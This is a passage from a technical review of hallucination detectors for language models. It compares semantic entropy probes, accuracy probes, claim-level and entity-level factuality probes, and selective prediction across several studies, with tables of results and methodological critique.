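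Sampling noise probably does the most damage near the threshold, where chance decides which label a question gets. If the model gives one meaning with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, ten samples will all agree about 35% of the time. The measured entropy is then 0 instead of 0.33, which changes the label only if the threshold lies between those values. The same noise would also have affected the 2024 evaluation, because Kossen and colleagues scored their probes against ten-sample labels. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes may have been errors in the labels.

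The size of the bias could matter more for transfer. For Gemma-3-12B, the ten-sample estimate had an average squared error of 0.09 on HotpotQA, a set of Wikipedia questions, and 1.79 on BioASQ. The same threshold may therefore correspond to different true entropies on different datasets. Grouping mistakes can bias the estimate in the opposite direction, as when the entailment check separates "1998" from "1 October 1998", so the net error in any set of SEP labels is hard to predict.

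### Fact-checked claims instead of entropy

The "long" answers in the SEP paper were single sentences. A biography or a report contains dozens of claims, some true and some false, so one score for the whole text is of little use.

Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, therefore score each claim separately. Jiatong Han, Muhammed Razzak, Jannik Kossen and Yarin Gal had all worked on SEPs; Shreshth Malik was not involved this time. The pipeline works as follows:

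1. A model writes a text of up to 512 tokens.
2. GPT-4o-mini splits it into short, self-contained claims and records where each one appears.
3. The same model, or a smaller one, reads each claim on its own.
4. A probe reads the hidden state at the claim's last token and estimates the probability that the claim is true.

For training, an automatic fact-checker labels each claim as supported or unsupported by searching the web. The probes learned from 1,500 to 4,500 claims per model about varied topics, and the researchers tested them on biographies of 30 people, which a separate checker had compared with Wikipedia. They also tried the probes on biographies by GPT-4o-mini, whose own hidden states are not public:

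| Model that reads the claims | AUROC on its own text | AUROC on GPT-4o-mini's text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.726 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.736 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.745 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.758 | 0.708 |

The factuality probes beat sampled semantic entropy and roughly matched the best sampling methods, with up to 100 times less computation. They still need more computation than SEPs, because another model has to extract the claims and the reading model has to process each one. SEPs were not among the baselines.

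The researchers behind SEPs changed the target for practical reasons. They object that training SEPs requires many generations, which take a lot of compute, and that SEPs had worked only on short answers. Sampled semantic entropy is also difficult to apply to long text because it needs a question that each claim would answer, and good questions are hard to write for complicated claims.

The costs of labelling had also changed since 2024, when entropy labels had the advantage of needing no correct answers. For long text, entropy labels require questions, repeated samples and comparisons for every claim, whereas the web-based fact-checker cost about $6.60 per 1,000 claims. This favours fact-checked labels where the web contains the answer, but less so for private documents or specialised fields that search engines cover badly.

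Han and colleagues also tried to make the models more truthful by holding a few important neurons about two standard deviations beyond their average values for true claims. The share of supported claims in Llama 3.1 8B's biographies rose from 59.9% to 66.4%, and three other models improved less. With only ten people per test, the result is suggestive at best, but unlike the earlier intervention on entropy neurons, this experiment measured whether the text became more accurate.

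### Detecting invented names and dates

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) look for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, instead of splitting the answer into claims. An entity occupies specific tokens, so a probe can flag it while the model is still writing.

To get labels, they had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for each entity in an answer and mark it as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. They treated the last two categories as hallucinations. They trained the main probes on about 25,000 labelled answers from five models. Some were ordinary linear probes. Others also used *adapters*, small sets of extra weights added to the language model during training, which can make the hidden states more informative.

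The labels are noisy, as the researchers' own checks show:

- A person who searched the web independently agreed with 84% of 50 labels. With so few labels, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.
- The researchers inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages, and the labelling system found 729 of them, or 80.6%.
- In the unaltered parts of those passages, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of entities.
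- Relabelling 224 answers with the stronger Claude Opus 4 changed AUROC by only about 0.01.

The last check is less reassuring than it looks, because two models from the same company may make the same mistakes. Even so, the probes did far better than the other methods. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | Long factual answers | Medical answers | TriviaQA | Maths problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
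| Sampled semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The training data did not include the medical and maths questions, so the results on them are good evidence of transfer. The TriviaQA scores make every method look better than it would on unfiltered questions, because the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none.

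The semantic entropy baseline was sampled entropy, not an SEP. Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before each entity, sampled ten continuations and measured how much their meanings differed. This may be a harsh test, because a model could correctly continue "She was born in" with either a year or a city. Farquhar and colleagues had avoided this problem by turning claims into questions. Han and colleagues also used questions, but semantic entropy still lost to their probes, so Obeso and colleagues' adaptation probably doesn't fully explain the poor result. Neither study shows how an SEP would have done.

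The best probes still miss about 30% of invented entities when they wrongly flag 10% of genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues also had Llama-3.3-70B stop and abstain whenever a probe score was too high. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, this reduced wrong answers from about 55 to 9 per 100 questions, but also reduced correct answers from about 21 to 10.

### Transfer between models

Both teams found that a probe on one model can be used to evaluate text from another. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, this usually lowered AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. Han and colleagues' probe on the 70B Llama scored 0.773 on text from the 405B model, slightly above the 405B model's own probe.

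This weakens one argument for using entropy as a target, which is that a model's hidden states should contain its own uncertainty but needn't contain the truth. A model reading someone else's text has no access to the writer's uncertainty. Its own knowledge can still help identify a dubious claim, and a probe trained on fact-checked labels can evidently detect that signal. Larger reading models did better in both studies, as one would expect if detection depends on knowledge.

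However, the transfer results don't show that truth is the better target. The reading and writing models were trained on overlapping data, so the same facts may be unfamiliar to both, and a probe could score well by detecting unfamiliarity rather than truth. The lower scores on GPT-4o-mini's text also suggest that some of the signal depends on which model wrote the text, although GPT-4o-mini's errors may just be harder to detect.

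The same ambiguity applies to SEPs, which may partly measure how hard a question is for any model. Settling this would require comparing otherwise identical probes trained on entropy labels and on fact-checked labels for the same long answers. Han and colleagues tested only probes trained on fact-checked labels.

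## Tests on newer models in 2026

For short answers, a direct comparison of entropy labels and correctness labels came in March 2026. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, ran sampled semantic entropy, an SEP and an accuracy probe on the same questions. They used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B) and three question sets. The new set, MedicalQA, consists of medical questions converted from multiple choice to open-ended form. These are the average AUROCs:

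| Question set | Sampled semantic entropy | SEP | Accuracy probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |

Sampling beat the SEP in all 12 combinations of model and question set, though for Gemma on BioASQ the margin was only 0.001. The accuracy probe beat the SEP in nine of them. The three exceptions were all on BioASQ, the set with the yes-no questions.

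Many of these gaps are within the error bars, because each test set had only about 150 questions. In a rough calculation that treats the errors as independent, the accuracy probe clearly beats the SEP only with Qwen on TriviaQA.

Both probes were logistic regressions on one layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and the researchers chose the best layer for each using only training questions. They trained the probes on about 700 questions per model and dataset, compared with about 2,000 in the 2024 short-answer tests, which also joined the hidden states of five layers. Larger probes with more data might have done better.

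Phillips and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same question set, so they didn't test the claim by Kossen and colleagues that SEPs transfer better to new datasets. Their results do weaken the case for SEPs on familiar data, where the two kinds of probe had been about equal in 2024. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes SEPs as designed to produce uncertainty signals with less computation "while retaining detection quality", but Phillips and colleagues found an average loss of 0.04 to 0.09 compared with sampling.

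### Confident errors

Even a perfect SEP would miss confident errors, the consistent mistakes that Farquhar warned about in 2024.

On TriviaQA, Qwen3 4B often gave the same wrong answer each time it was sampled. Phillips and colleagues plotted each question's semantic entropy against its accuracy-probe score and found many questions with zero entropy, including both right and wrong answers. The accuracy probe gave those questions a range of scores and often rated the wrong answers as riskier. For this model, the accuracy probe reached an AUROC of 0.888, compared with 0.844 for sampled entropy and 0.779 for the SEP.

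The ranking was different for other models. Sampled entropy beat the accuracy probe on TriviaQA by about 0.07 for both Llama and Ministral, and the two methods tied for Gemma. A detector that works well on one model may therefore not be the best choice for another.

TruthfulQA is a much harder test for entropy, because its 817 questions target common misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed semantic entropy from five answers per question and got an AUROC of 0.58, while accuracy probes reached 0.77 to 0.92. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so the models were barely less consistent when wrong. They also report that probes trained on semantic entropy failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, but give no figures.

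The comparison has two weaknesses. The accuracy probes scored answers supplied by the dataset, whereas the entropy came from answers the model generated. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which produces less varied answers than the 1.0 used by Phillips and colleagues. *HACK* (2025), a study of hallucinations that models produce with high certainty, found more of them in Mistral models when the temperature dropped from 1.0 to 0.5. Some errors that look confident at one temperature might therefore appear as confabulations at another.

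TruthfulQA results are also weak evidence of how common such errors are in ordinary use. P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is right, scored 0.48 on TruthfulQA with Qwen2-7B but 0.93 to 0.95 on three standard question sets. Cho and colleagues don't report semantic entropy for those three sets.

### Answering only when the risk is low

A hospital or a law firm is more likely to want a system that gets no more than 10% of its answers wrong than one with a certain AUROC. *Selective prediction* is meant to provide this by having the system answer only when the risk score is below a threshold. Phillips and colleagues set the threshold using a separate set of questions with known answers, choosing the highest value that kept the error rate at or below the target.

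Confident errors can make a strict error-rate target impossible to meet. Suppose 100 questions have zero entropy and the model gets 15 of them wrong. Their scores are identical, so the system has to answer all 100 or none, and answering them gives an error rate of 15%. Lowering the threshold can't reduce this to 10%. An SEP's scores are rarely identical, but the same problem arises if the confident errors are scattered among its lowest scores.

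For Ministral 8B on BioASQ, neither sampled entropy nor the SEP could get the error rate below 15% while the model still answered a useful share of the questions. At strict targets, the actual error rate stayed well above the target.

Phillips and colleagues then combined each entropy score with the accuracy probe's score in a small logistic regression. They measured the average distance between the requested error rate $\alpha$ and the rate $R(\alpha)$ on the test questions, which they call target calibration error:

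$$\text{TCE} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} |R(\alpha) - \alpha|$$

The set of targets $\mathcal{A}$ runs from 5% to 30%. In the averages below, a higher AUROC and a lower TCE are better:

| Question set | Measure | SEP | Accuracy probe | Both combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.801 | 0.824 |
| TriviaQA | TCE | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.063 |
| BioASQ | AUROC | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.732 |
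| BioASQ | TCE | 0.189 | 0.215 | 0.179 |
| MedicalQA | AUROC | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.662 |
| MedicalQA | TCE | 0.551 | 0.491 | 0.498 |

On TriviaQA, combining an SEP with an accuracy probe nearly matched sampled entropy's AUROC of 0.826 without sampling extra answers. But most of the gain came from the accuracy probe. Adding that probe to an SEP raised AUROC by 0.046 on average, while adding an SEP to an accuracy probe raised it by only 0.012. The combination also needs correctness labels, and the main practical advantage of SEPs is that they don't. Someone who already has those labels gains little from training an SEP as well.

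The combination lowered the SEP's AUROC in three of the 12 cases. All three were on BioASQ, and in each the SEP alone had beaten the accuracy probe. TCE also got worse in three cases. On MedicalQA, the models answered only 17% to 23% of the questions correctly, and no method came close to meeting the targets.

Phillips and colleagues report that adding the accuracy probe to sampled entropy consistently improved AUROC, but their detailed results show a decline in seven of the 12 cases. The largest drop was for Ministral on MedicalQA, from 0.772 to 0.628. A likely cause is that they trained the combining step on the same questions as the accuracy probe. A probe looks more reliable on questions it was trained on, so the combining step may have given it too much weight.

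### Familiar names and wrong answers

A July 2026 study of Polish models, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), at first seems to favour entropy over internal activations. Brzezinka asked four Bielik models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 who don't exist. The models almost never declined to answer, with only two refusals and one hedge found in an audit of 2,520 answers.

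The activation-based signal was *dispersion*, which measures whether activity within a layer is concentrated in a few neurons or spread over many. It requires no training and no generation of extra answers. Dispersion separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98, compared with 0.71 to 0.83 for semantic entropy computed from five samples. But it was poor at separating right from wrong answers about the famous athletes. With the 11B model it scored 0.68, slightly below a simple measure of uncertainty about the answer's first token. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 on the three larger models.

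Those last two results come from different tests. Brzezinka scored semantic entropy on all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, whereas dispersion was tested on detecting errors about the 42 famous ones. The first test is much easier because a detector can do well by picking out unfamiliar names.

Dispersion might have done just as well on it. With the 11B model, a strict judge accepted all the answers for 19 famous athletes, which leaves 107 athletes with errors, 84 of them obscure or invented. Suppose that dispersion ranks those 84 as riskier than the 19 about 97% of the time, as it does for famous athletes in general, and only guesses on the remaining 23. Its AUROC would then be

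$$\frac{84}{107} \times 0.97 + \frac{23}{107} \times 0.5 \approx 0.87$$

which is the same as the score for semantic entropy. The study is therefore good evidence that semantic entropy can catch errors about unfamiliar people, and weak evidence that it beats activations at the same job. It didn't include an SEP.

The results for famous athletes also suggest that confident errors could make up a larger share of mistakes as models improve. Average entropy fell from 0.91 with the smallest model to 0.26 with the largest, and accuracy rose. But Brzezinka notes that a consistent answer from a larger model may still contain an invented detail.

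### Predicting the spread of answers

An SEP reduces the sampled answers to a single label, high or low. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, tried to keep more information. They sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 training questions and used an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings would be close together. They then trained a small neural network to predict where the answers would fall, using only the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

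The prediction is a mixture of bell curves,

$$q(z \mid h) = \sum_k \pi_k(h)\, \mathcal{N}(z; \mu_k(h), \sigma_k^2(h))$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $z$ is a position in the space of meanings, and each curve has a weight $\pi_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a width $\sigma_k$. The risk score is $-\log \int q(z \mid h)^2\, dz$. It is low when the predicted answers are bunched together and high when they are spread out.

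This richer target didn't produce a better error detector. The table gives the average AUROC over seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. MMLU is a set of exam questions, which the researchers limited to those that make sense without answer options:

| Method | TriviaQA | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled semantic entropy | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| SEP | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Accuracy probe | 0.771 | 0.679 |
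| Semantic self-distillation | 0.708 | 0.623 |

SEPs again scored below both accuracy probes and sampling on familiar data. This is useful confirmation because the test sets were larger, at 1,000 questions each, and the SEP labels came from 32 samples instead of ten. The gap between SEPs and accuracy probes on TriviaQA was only 0.012, so part of the larger gap in the March study may come from its small samples or its choice of models.

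On TriviaQA, the trained network beat the measured spread of the 32 answers on four of the seven models, even though it had learned to predict that spread. Phillips and colleagues attribute this partly to smoothing. When a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, the measured spread is zero, but the network may still predict some spread if the question resembles others on which the model's answers varied. It may therefore catch some confident errors that sampling misses. An SEP could benefit in the same way, but SEPs scored lower on average in both studies than the sampled entropy they imitate, so any such benefit was too small to make up for their other errors.

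The predicted distribution can also be used to score a particular answer, which an SEP that uses only the prompt cannot do. These scores were very good for detecting answers taken at random from other questions, with AUROCs from 0.90 to 0.99. For wrong answers to the question asked, AUROCs were only 0.52 to 0.62.

### A mislabelled baseline

The largest set of "SEP" results from 2026 doesn't involve SEPs at all. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets covering question answering, summaries, maths, code and other tasks. The detector they call SEP scored anywhere from 0.51, on answers based on retrieved documents, to 0.88, on choosing software tools. These are its AUROCs for question answering, next to two other detectors:

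| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "SEP" | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| Sampled semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| SAPLMA, an accuracy probe | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Li and colleagues say in their appendix that they trained the probe they call an SEP to predict 1 for a hallucination and 0 for a correct answer. Semantic entropy plays no part in this training, although a summary table in the same appendix lists "semantic-entropy supervision". This would explain why the probe beats sampled entropy by 0.185 with Llama 3.1 8B, which would be remarkable if it had been trained to imitate that entropy.

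By that description, the detector is an accuracy probe, so its scores aren't evidence for or against real SEPs. Anyone who takes them from the main results table will be comparing the wrong method. The sampled entropy baseline also looks weak, because it used five answers per question and weighted each by the probability of its whole text, which can let one short answer dominate the calculation.

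### Evidence on transfer

The best argument for SEPs in 2024 was their lead over accuracy probes on new datasets. In the only independent test of that lead found so far, run in 2025 on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy probes did better. The self-distillation study's networks lost only 0.04 to 0.05 in AUROC when switched between TriviaQA and MMLU, but its main text gives no such figure for SEPs or accuracy probes.

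Newer work confirms that accuracy probes often transfer badly. In *TriLens* (2026), the accuracy probe SAPLMA fell from 0.778 on familiar datasets to 0.678 on new ones. The paper's own detector, which uses the entropy of next-token predictions read from each layer, fell less, from 0.907 to 0.848. This fits the idea that uncertainty transfers between datasets better than other cues. But the result doesn't apply directly to SEPs, which use entropy as a training label rather than as an input.

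How well accuracy probes work on new datasets also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how far the probes beat a baseline of always guessing the more common label. On new datasets, probes for a Llama model kept 81% of that margin, while probes for Gemma and Qwen models did worse than the baseline.

Signals of familiarity seem to transfer better. Brzezinka trained linear probes to separate famous from invented names in one field, such as athletes, and tested them in others, such as writers. Average AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99, depending on the model, although some scores dropped to about 0.65 when the question's wording also changed. If SEPs partly detect unfamiliar subjects, this could explain why they transferred well in 2024. But an accuracy probe could learn the same signal, and the probes Obeso and colleagues trained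 on fact-checked long answers also worked on new kinds of question.

Training on a mix of datasets may remove much of the accuracy probes' disadvantage. When Cho and colleagues trained the probes only on TruthfulQA, average AUROC on three other datasets was between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several datasets together, excluding the test dataset, raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models they tried. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 0.394 to 0.806. This adds to the doubts about the 2024 comparison, which probably used single-dataset training.
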